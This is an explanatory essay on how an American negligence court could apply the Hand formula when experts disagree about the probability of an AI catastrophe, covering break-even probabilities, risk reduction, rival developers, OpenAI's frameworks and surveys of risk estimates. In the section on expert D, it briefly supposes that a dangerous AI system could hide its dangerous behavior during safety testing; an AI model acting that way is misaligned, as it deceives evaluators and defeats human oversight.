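# How a court could choose a probability when experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk

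## Why a negligence court needs a probability

Under American negligence law, people and companies pay for harm they cause by carelessness. A company whose AI system caused a catastrophe could be sued for negligence. The plaintiff (the person suing) would have to show that each of four elements is more likely true than not. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, a chapter of an online law textbook, lists them as duty, breach, causation and damages. The defendant must have owed the plaintiff some care and fallen short of it, and the shortfall must have caused a harm that the law recognizes.

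The probability of a catastrophe bears mainly on breach, the defendant's failure to take enough care. Courts usually compare the defendant's care with the care a reasonable person would have taken. Under a Wisconsin jury instruction quoted in CALI's *Negligence*, a person is negligent "when he fails to exercise ordinary care." Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, explains that the plaintiff usually names a precaution the defendant left out and argues that the defendant could and should have taken it. Nobody has to take every precaution, since some cost far more than the danger warrants. The two sides therefore argue about how the cost of the precaution compares with the danger it would have averted.

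### Carroll Towing and the Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand put that comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a barge called the *Anna C* in a busy part of New York harbor. Soon afterwards the barge broke loose and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left the evening before. The companies behind the tug argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

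Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He wrote that "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P." The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner lost a third of its compensation for the sinking.

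Lawyers call the test the Hand formula. In *Mesman v. Crane Pro Services* (2008), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, restated the formula, defining P more exactly as the probability of the accident that the precaution would have prevented. P is therefore the risk reduction, the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the probability of the harm.

Pandya imagines a railroad whose trains have a 50 percent chance each year of setting fire to nearby crops, with an average loss of $200,000 per fire. Spark arresters would cost $35,000 a year and reduce the chance to 30 percent. They would save an average of $40,000 a year (20 percent of $200,000), so the railroad is negligent if it doesn't use them. Electrifying the track would end the fires and save an average of $100,000 a year, but it would cost $200,000, so the railroad is not negligent if it doesn't electrify.

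When the parties agree about the money but disagree about the chances, it is easier to do the same calculation by dividing the cost of the precaution by the loss. The result is the break-even probability. Under the Hand formula, omitting the precaution is negligent if it would have reduced the risk by more than that. For the spark arresters, the break-even probability is 17.5 percent ($35,000 divided by $200,000), and they reduce the chance of fire by 20 percentage points, so omitting them is negligent. Electrification would have to reduce the chance of fire by more than 100 points to justify its cost, and it can reduce it by only 50.

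### The example case

Suppose an AI developer releases a system without a precaution that would have cost $50 million, such as another round of safety testing. A catastrophe follows and causes $100 billion in losses, and the victims sue. This example takes the loss figure as given, although it would include deaths, and putting a price on those is contested. The break-even probability is $50 million divided by $100 billion, or 1 in 2,000.

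Three qualified experts testify about the risk reduction. Expert A puts it at 1 in 1,000,000, expert B at 1 in 10,000, and expert C at 1 in 100.

| Expert | Risk reduction | Expected loss avoided | Cost of precaution | Under the Hand formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $50 million | Not negligent |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $50 million | Not negligent |
| C | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $50 million | Negligent |

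The developer did the same thing in every row, but on C's figure the precaution was worth twenty times its price, and on A's it cost 500 times what it was worth. Arguing about the price would not help much, because on C's figure the developer is negligent for omitting any precaution that cost less than $1 billion, while on A's it is excused for omitting any that cost more than $100,000. Almost any realistic bill for safety work at a large AI company falls between those two sums, so the court has to decide whose probability to use.

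The chance of a harm still matters after the harm has happened, because the formula concerns the decision to go without the precaution, and the developer made that decision before anyone knew the outcome. Pandya makes the same point about the railroad, where the comparison uses the expected cost of fires, regardless of what a particular farmer lost. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 can still occur, so its occurrence does not by itself show that A was wrong.

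### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability can be a measured frequency, the share of past cases of a given kind in which the event occurred. If a railroad's trains started a fire in ten of the last twenty years, the frequency is 50 percent, and either side can check it against the record. They may still disagree about which years to include.

A probability can also be a degree of belief, a number for how strongly a person expects something given what they know. Someone who puts the chance of a coup in a country this year at 1 in 100 expects it about as strongly as they would expect to draw the only black ball from an urn of 100 balls. They didn't get that number by counting coups across identical years in identical countries. Two careful people can look at the same evidence and reach different degrees of belief without either having miscounted.

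For a first-of-its-kind catastrophe, only the degree of belief is available, because there are no earlier catastrophes to count. Their absence favors expert A only very weakly, since it would be likely under either a high or a low estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer has already released twenty systems without a catastrophe. The probability of that record would be about 82 percent if each release had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, and about 99.8 percent if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The earlier systems may also have been too weak to cause a catastrophe at all, in which case their record is not evidence about the risk from a more capable system.

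The risk reduction is even harder to observe. Measuring it as a frequency would require releases with the precaution, comparable releases without it, and enough catastrophes in each group to compare the rates. An expert can use frequencies for parts of the problem, such as how often a safeguard fails in testing, but must use judgment to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The figures given by A, B and C are therefore degrees of belief, however much data each expert has.

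### Who decides what

In an American negligence trial, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides the facts. According to *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a teaching outline from Lewis & Clark Law School, the judge settles what standard of care applies, and the jury then decides whether the defendant breached it, unless there is no real issue of fact. Steenson (2023) quotes the same rule from the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that rule, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care when reasonable minds can differ about it.

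The judge can keep a probability from the jury either by ruling that an expert's testimony is inadmissible or by ruling that the plaintiff's evidence would be legally insufficient to support a verdict even if the jury believed all of it.

Courts came out on different sides of that line in two cases about Vermont road accidents. Vermont law at the time let a guest passenger recover only for "gross" negligence. In *Conway v. O'Brien*, the Second Circuit took away an injured passenger's award, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1941, holding in an opinion by Justice Reed that there was enough evidence to go to a jury. In *Moisan v. Loftus*, a truck hit a frozen patch of lake water near midnight at over fifty miles an hour, and the trial judge directed a verdict for the driver. Hand (1949) upheld that ruling because the chance that the truck would leave the road had been slight, so the court decided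 a question of probability as a matter of law, without a jury.

In some cases, including *Carroll Towing*, the trial judge finds the facts without a jury. A federal judge who does this must set out findings and reasons, which a higher court can examine. A jury can usually just announce who won, without revealing what probability it had in mind, if it had one.

In the example case, these rulings could decide the outcome. If the judge excludes C, both remaining figures fall below the break-even probability, so on the arithmetic alone the plaintiffs have no case to put to a jury. If the judge admits C, reasonable minds can differ, and the jury may find for either side.

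### Arithmetic or guide

The formula is much better known in law schools than in courtrooms. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found 57 citations of *Carroll Towing* in the federal appeals courts and 49 in all the state courts from 1947 to July 2002. Twenty-five of the 57 came from the Seventh Circuit after Richard Posner, the formula's best-known advocate, became a judge there. Wright also reports that standard jury instructions almost never include the formula, and Pandya agrees that juries do not usually hear of it. *Sleight of Hand*, an article critical of Posner, says there is no evidence that jurors understand ordinary care in the formula's terms.

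Wright has a side in this debate, since he believes that negligence law rests on rights and fairness, but his counts do not depend on that belief. They may understate the formula's influence, because a lawyer can weigh cost against risk without citing *Carroll Towing*. Wright quotes Stephen Gilles, who found that the leading treatises and the courts of most states endorse this kind of weighing, though the courts seldom carry it out. Scholars disagree about whether Posner did. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.*, Brenner Johnson (2020) describes him as applying the formula when he refused to hold a hotel liable for an intruder's assault on a guest, and objects that the formula undervalues the harm of sexual violence. Wright maintains that Posner never managed to resolve the question of negligence with the formula in any case.

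Litigants sometimes bring real figures, and favorable ones can apparently get a plaintiff's case to a jury, though they do not bind the jury. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a suit in which Maria Calles argued that the Scripto company should have made its lighters childproof. The change would have cost $50 million and avoided an estimated $200 million to $270 million in deaths and injuries. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that a jury could infer negligence, and the parties settled. According to the same article, Ford defended the fuel system of its Pinto car by arguing that a safety feature would have cost $137 million and saved only $49.5 million, but the jury found Ford negligent.

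Hand himself did not trust the arithmetic. Wright points out that Hand put no numbers on P, L or B in *Carroll Towing*, and in an earlier opinion Hand had described the question of negligence as a "choice between incommensurables," left to juries because they were most likely to reflect common standards. In *Moisan* he restated the formula with different letters and then criticized it. He thought only the burden of taking care could ever be estimated as a quantity, and often not even that. The possible injuries varied too widely. Probability could be estimated in theory "if any statistics were available," but "they never are," and it also changed with the severity of the injury being considered. He thought the formula was useful, if at all, "to center attention upon which one of the factors may be determinative."

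Wright reads this passage as nearly abandoning the test, and Hand did not refer to the test in a negligence opinion after that case. But later in *Moisan*, Hand used the formula in the modest way he had described, treating probability as the factor that separated gross from ordinary negligence. Later courts have kept that use. In *Washington v. Louisiana Power and Light Co.*, for example, the court quoted Hand's remark about centering attention.

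Hand's "never" was too strong, since fires started by children with lighters are common enough to count, and Calles had studies and expert testimony to rely on. Pandya also cites Grossman, Cearley and Cole, who argued in 2006 that insurance markets have the best information for estimating the variables. But insurers have no claims history for a disaster that has never happened, and Hand's complaint about missing statistics is correct for such a disaster.

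A court might decide to drop the numbers and use the formula only as a guide. That works well enough when a rough judgment will do. Calles's estimate of the benefit was at least four times the cost, so the true benefit could have been half the estimate and still exceeded the cost. In the example case, a rough judgment is not enough. The cost is large, the loss is enormous, and the answer depends on P, which a jury would have to describe in words such as "slight." All three experts could accept that word, since even C thinks the precaution had only a 1 in 100 chance of making a difference. Yet the developer is negligent if C's estimate is right and not negligent if B's is.

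## Total risk and the part a precaution would remove

The three experts in the example case testified about how much the precaution would have reduced the risk. Published estimates of AI risk, including those from surveys of researchers, usually give a total instead, such as the chance that AI of any kind will cause human extinction or a similar disaster by 2100. Multiplying that total by the loss would overstate the value of the precaution, because the total covers everyone's systems for decades and includes all the risk that would have remained if the developer had taken the precaution. For example, a lawyer who multiplied a total of 10 percent by a $100 billion loss would tell the jury that a $50 million precaution was worth $10 billion.

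### The precaution the defendant left out

A plaintiff in a negligence case must show that some untaken precaution would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it, according to a summary by the law professor Bruce Chapman that Guttel quotes in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (2007). Showing that the defendant's activity was dangerous isn't enough. According to Grady, in *A New Positive Economic Theory of Negligence* (1983), a plaintiff can offer several untaken precautions as alternatives. The court must then consider separately whether each would have prevented the harm.

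Section 3 of the Third Restatement, reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, part of an online casebook, lists three primary factors: how likely the person's conduct was to result in harm, how severe the harm might be, and "the burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk of harm." The third factor is the burden of reducing the risk, so it makes sense to compare it with the reduction. Someone could instead read the first two factors as the total risk and weigh that total against the burden, but Pandya's railroad shows why that reading fails. Its trains cause an average of $100,000 in fire losses a year, so if the total counted, the railroad would have to buy any gadget that cost less than $100,000, including one that prevented no fires.

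Hand's formula has the same ambiguity, but Hand himself applied it to the reduction in risk (Grady 2013, *Causation and Foreseeability*). He followed the same logic for the damages in *Carroll Towing*, where he separated the collision damage from the sinking damage (Feldman and Kim 2002, *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*). A bargee on board could have prevented only the sinking, so the barge's owner bore a share of the sinking damage and none of the collision damage.

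### One more unit of care

Many precautions are a matter of degree. For example, a developer can test a system for a week or for a year. Economists use marginal analysis to compare the cost of each additional unit of care with the expected harm it would prevent. Posner and the economist William Landes used it in their account of negligence. In Grady's summary, a defendant has taken enough care when the cost of precautions plus the expected cost of accidents is as low as possible. Below that level of care, another unit would save more than it cost. Grady gives the example of a motorist slowing down in a school zone. Each reduction in speed removes some risk but lengthens the trip, and the motorist should slow down more when children are crowding the sidewalk than at midnight.

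Grady thinks the most plausible way for a court to find a breach is to identify one further precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. The court doesn't have to work out the ideal amount of care.

Suppose the developer in the example case could have bought three rounds of testing at $50 million each. The first would have reduced the risk by 1 in 500, the second by a further 1 in 1,000 and the third by a further 1 in 4,000. With a $100 billion loss, the rounds would have reduced the expected loss by $200 million, $100 million and $25 million. A developer that stopped after two rounds was not negligent under the formula, because the third would have cost twice what it was worth. But if the plaintiffs compared three rounds with none, the third would seem justified too, because all three together would have cost $150 million and reduced the expected loss by $325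 million.

Sometimes it makes sense to evaluate precautions as a package. In a variation on the railroad problem, Pandya raises the price of the spark arresters to $50,000, which is more than the $40,000 of fire losses they avoid. A $15,000 water tank isn't worth buying on its own either, since it avoids only $12,500. But he supposes that the two together cost $65,000 and avoid $89,500, so the railroad should have bought both. An AI developer's monitoring software and its emergency shutdown team might also work better together, since an alarm is of little use if nobody can respond to it. An expert needs to know exactly which precaution or package the plaintiffs have chosen before estimating how much risk it would have removed.

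### Converting a headline figure

An expert who starts with the total risk from all AI can still estimate, in three steps, how much of that risk a precaution would remove. For example, the expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1 in 5.

The first step is to narrow the risk from all AI to the risk from the defendant's systems. If the expert thinks those systems account for one twentieth of the total, the figure falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 100.

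The second is to go from the century to the relevant period. The developer may release dozens of systems by 2100, and the case concerns one of them, which was in use for two years. If the expert assigns a fifth of the developer's share to that system in those years, the figure falls to 1 in 500. Dividing the risk evenly over the rest of the century would give a much smaller number, but that assumes every year is equally dangerous. An expert who expects the danger to peak soon would give these two years more than an even share, and one who thinks only much more capable systems could cause a catastrophe would give them almost none.

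The last step is to estimate how much of this system's risk the precaution would have removed. If the precaution would have prevented one catastrophe in ten, the risk reduction is 1 in 5,000. That is below the break-even probability of 1 in 2,000, so expert testimony that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe favors the developer.

Each of the three fractions is a judgment, and their errors multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 135,000, a range that includes the break-even probability. An expert who started from an estimate of the chance of extinction would also have to raise it before applying the fractions, because it leaves out smaller disasters, such as a $100 billion loss.

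### The expert with the highest total

The table below splits the risk reductions given by A, B and C into two parts and adds a fourth expert, D. Total risk is the chance that this system would cause the catastrophe during the relevant period without the precaution, so the first two steps of the conversion are already complete.

| Expert | Total risk | Share removed by the precaution | Risk reduction | Expected loss avoided | Under the Hand formula |
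|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | Not negligent |
| B | 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | Not negligent |
| C | 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | Negligent |
| D | 1 in 2 | 0.01% | 1 in 20,000 | $5 million | Not negligent |

D thinks the system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, five times C's figure. But D also thinks the precaution would have removed only one ten-thousandth of that risk, perhaps because a system capable of causing a catastrophe could easily have hidden its dangerous behavior during another round of testing. D's estimate of the risk reduction is half of B's, and on that estimate the developer was not negligent in skipping the precaution to save $50 million. If a court wrongly compared the total risks with the break-even probability, only A's would fall below it, and the developer would be negligent on the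 evidence of B, C and D.

The breakdown also shows that C's estimates of the total risk and of the share removed are each ten times B's. A court that accepted B's total and C's share, or C's total and B's share, would get a risk reduction of 1 in 1,000, which is above break-even. B's testimony therefore clears the developer only if the court accepts both of B's estimates. The share removed is probably easier to investigate than the total, since a developer can test a safeguard.

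D's testimony might hurt the developer's case if the plaintiffs chose another precaution. Suppose D thinks a six-month delay would have removed a tenth of the risk. The reduction would then be 1 in 20, worth $5 billion, and the developer would be negligent if the delay cost less than that.

If the precaution is not releasing the system at all, total risk becomes the right figure, because that precaution would have removed all of the system's risk. The burden would then be everything the system was worth to the developer and its users. The release would have to be worth $50 billion to be justified on D's figures, and $1 billion on B's. But American courts rarely examine whether an activity was worth carrying on. Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that they would struggle to put a value on an activity. He quotes Posner's view that courts should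 not be expected to decide whether canals would have been safer than railroads, although the formula "followed literally" would require it. Weil contrasts this with *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside her home. Lord Reid refused to take the difficulty of precautions into account. In his view, a club that could not avoid putting people in substantial danger had to stop using the ground for cricket. The club still won, because he thought the risk was extremely small.

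D's evidence would also matter more under strict liability, which makes a defendant pay for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Grady says two of the most important reasons for imposing strict liability are that the risk is high and that reasonable care can't eliminate it. D describes roughly that kind of risk.

### When a rival would have done the same

A developer might accept C's figures and still argue that taking the precaution would have achieved nothing, because a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous system without it. The strength of this argument depends on how the dangers from the two systems are related.

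If each system could independently cause a catastrophe, the argument hardly helps. Suppose the rival's system also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing one. Without the precaution, the chance that at least one of the two systems does so is 19 percent. The precaution lowers the developer's own risk to 9 percent and the combined chance to 18.1 percent. That reduction of 0.9 percentage points is still worth $900 million, and it would be 1 point if the rival did not exist.

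The argument is stronger when one danger can take the place of the other. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever system lacks the safeguard. Adding the safeguard to one system would not have reduced the risk if an unprotected rival was certain to be available, but it would have reduced the risk somewhat if the rival was only likely to be available. On C's figures, the risk reduction falls below break-even only if the chance that the rival would have provided the same help is above 95 percent. The developer would need evidence for that chance too, and experts could disagree about it as much as they do about the catastrophe.

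But the rival can make the same argument. Suppose two developers each leave out the $50 million safeguard, and that the risk would have fallen by 1 in 100 if both had included it, a reduction worth $1 billion. When the victims sue, each developer points out that the terrorist could have gone to the other. If a court accepts this from both, it will find neither negligent, even though together they omitted a precaution worth ten times its $100 million price.

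Economists have studied a similar problem in accidents where both the injurer and the victim could have taken care. Feldman and Kim describe a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost $1,000. The injurer can prevent it for $60, and the victim can halve the chance for $40. If neither spends anything, the injurer is negligent, because $60 would have avoided an expected loss of $100. If the victim has already spent the $40, the expected loss is only $50, and the injurer is not negligent for declining to spend $60.

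That result takes the victim's actual behavior as given. A court could instead judge each side as if the other had acted efficiently, in the way that minimizes total cost. Here total cost is lowest when the injurer spends $60 and the victim spends nothing, so the injurer is negligent whatever the victim did. Feldman and Kim call this the usual approach in modern economic models of liability and report that Landes and Posner adopted it after using a simpler method that ignored the other side's behavior.

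If the approach applies to two developers as it does to an injurer and a victim, neither developer could use the other's missing safeguard as an excuse. The court would assume that the rival had included the safeguard, in which case the first developer's safeguard would have reduced the risk by 1 in 100. The court would make the same assumption when judging the rival, and both would be negligent.

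A court that assumes efficient behavior can fault an injurer for not spending $60 to avoid a $50 loss, as in Feldman and Kim's example. The justification is that people who expect courts to judge them this way will all take the right care in advance. That reasoning applies to developers that American courts can reach, but much less to a foreign rival or a model that anyone can already download. A developer that proves the unprotected system was already available, and that nobody could have withdrawn it, has a much better argument than one that only predicts what a competitor would have done.

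The Restatement helps the plaintiffs somewhat because its first factor is the likelihood that "the person's conduct" will result in harm, which concerns the defendant's conduct rather than the industry's. Ordinarily a defendant is not liable if the harm would have happened without its negligence, but Grady notes that courts relax this causation rule when two people are responsible for separate causes, each sufficient to produce the harm. If two people carelessly start fires and either fire would have burned down a house, neither can avoid liability by arguing that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. This exception applies to causes that were actually operating, so it would not directly answer the same argument from a developer whose rival had not yet released anything.

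### Marginal risk in OpenAI's frameworks

In AI policy, "marginal risk" means the risk that one system adds to the danger other systems and tools already create, so a rival's release can reduce a system's marginal risk. The term would have a different meaning in Landes and Posner's analysis.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for its most dangerous models, covers the case where another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the baseline risk and make its own safeguards less effective, which is essentially the rival-developer argument. OpenAI may then adjust its own required safeguards, but only after it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must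 also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions are stricter than the argument a developer might make in court. The competitor's release must already have happened, so a prediction of one is not enough. The last condition also prevents two developers from each citing the other to justify weaker safeguards, since each would have to remain more protective than the other. But it does not stop several careful developers from weakening their safeguards together until they are only slightly more protective than the least careful one. OpenAI itself decides whether the increase in overall risk is meaningful, although it promises to share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger.

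OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the clause in shorter form, saying that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported objections to that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. Rivals' systems can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, because under the same framework the company's safety advisory group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

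In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document sorts models into risk tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats compared with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases do not change the baseline. The baseline for the lowest cyberattack tier moves, because that tier includes models whose help is equivalent to publicly available resources, and those improve as other developers release systems. Suppose a new model gives a novice exactly as much help with a known pathogen as a rival's 2025 model. It would add nothing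 to a baseline that included the rival's model, but it could still reach the second tier when measured against the tools of 2021.

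## Where the estimates come from and why they differ

An expert witness who needs a figure for the total risk from AI can take one from a survey of AI researchers, a panel of forecasters, or an individual's public statement. These figures run from below 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, a spread about as wide as the one between A and C in the example case. Part of the spread exists because people are estimating the chances of different events. The rest is real disagreement, which months of discussion have barely reduced.

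### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 replied. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean far above the median, so two witnesses could truthfully cite the same survey to a jury, one giving 5 percent and the other 16 percent.

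AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. A quarter of the researchers answered 1 percent or less and another quarter answered 25 percent or more, according to figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from.

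### Forecasting panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

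The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The panelists answered once assuming that AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant to human workers, and once assuming that it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans. The table shows the median answers.

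| Source | Group | Event caused by AI | Period and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | 5% |
| Portfolio, on the 2024 survey | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No end date | 10% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
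| 2022 tournament | AI experts | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | More than 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | More than 10% of people die | By 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts | More than 10% of people die | By 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

The two AI Impacts rows can be compared with each other, and so can the tournament experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the same event. The 3 percent for extinction can't be compared with the researchers' 5 or 10 percent, because the researchers' question also covered disempowerment and had no end date. The last two rows don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because their overall estimate would depend on how likely they think each kind of progress is.

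### Individual estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade," which leaves less than half as much time. According to the Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger was giving a personal view and considers the risk from today's models low. His testimony could therefore help the developer of a system similar to today's models.

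Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate." In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said nobody knows how to estimate it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly, which could cover much more than extinction. Some statements contain no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. A court couldn't compare that with a break-even probability without asking him what he meant.

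Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9 percent, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026). He argues that no AI system so far has been completely reliable. At the other extreme, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the risk below 0.01 percent. He expects engineers to build safe objectives into AI systems, much as they have made other machines safe. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about how hard advanced AI will be to control.

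### Definitions and conditions

An estimate can change a hundredfold depending on how a catastrophe is defined. Researchers at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk and defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of the categories more than 10 percent likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave probabilities between 0.08 and 1 percent that a tenth of humanity would die by the same year.

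Neither event matches the loss in the example case. The closest published question, also from the Institute's panel, is probably whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent. But an AI error that brought down one airliner would count, so the chance of a $100 billion loss could be far smaller.

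The MIT researchers also asked their experts to imagine that the world had adopted cost-effective safety measures. The experts' estimates fell for every risk, though five stayed above 10 percent. These decreases are closer to a measure of risk reduction than most published figures, but they reflect safety measures adopted worldwide.

The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as its definitions. On the Institute's panel, the median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is close to certain that humanity will go extinct if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone could accept that claim and still give a low overall probability of extinction because they expect governments to stop anyone from trying.

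Low estimates can also depend partly on an unstated assumption that people will take precautions. Some of the Institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A developer can't fairly use their low estimates to show that a precaution was unnecessary. A reader makes the same point about regulation in a comment under Hanania's article. A lawyer should ask experts which safety measures they assumed when making their estimates.

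### Wording and who answers

AI Impacts asked about human extinction or disempowerment in three ways, giving each version to a different random group of respondents. In 2023, the general version and a version limited to the next hundred years both had a median answer of 5 percent. The third version covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent. Any such catastrophe would also count under the general version, so the narrower event can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

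Wording has a larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are presumably made up of tasks, and the paper has no firm explanation for the 69-year gap. Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at which the probability would reach a given level.

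Estimates can also depend on the scale people use to answer. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, their median answer was a few percent. When it asked another group for odds and showed them examples of very rare events, the median was below one in a million. People who answer in percentages may write 1 when they mean "very unlikely," but 1 percent is twenty times the break-even probability in the example case.

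People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have worried instead that people who fear AI are more likely to respond, since only 15 percent of those invited responded in 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else. This is good evidence against the critics' explanation, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right.

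Selection was much stronger at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was between 40 and 60 percent before the event. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may also have raised the answers.

Agreement among sources is weak evidence if they learned from one another. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Nearly a fifth of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the models were probably trained on published estimates. An expert who consulted ten of them would mostly get the same opinions ten times. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of ten researchers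 who read the same arguments.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, the Institute tested whether skeptical and concerned forecasters would agree if they had time to understand each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes the experiment, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven participants were concerned about AI and eleven were skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read arguments from both sides, discussed them and looked for future events that would change their minds.

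Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

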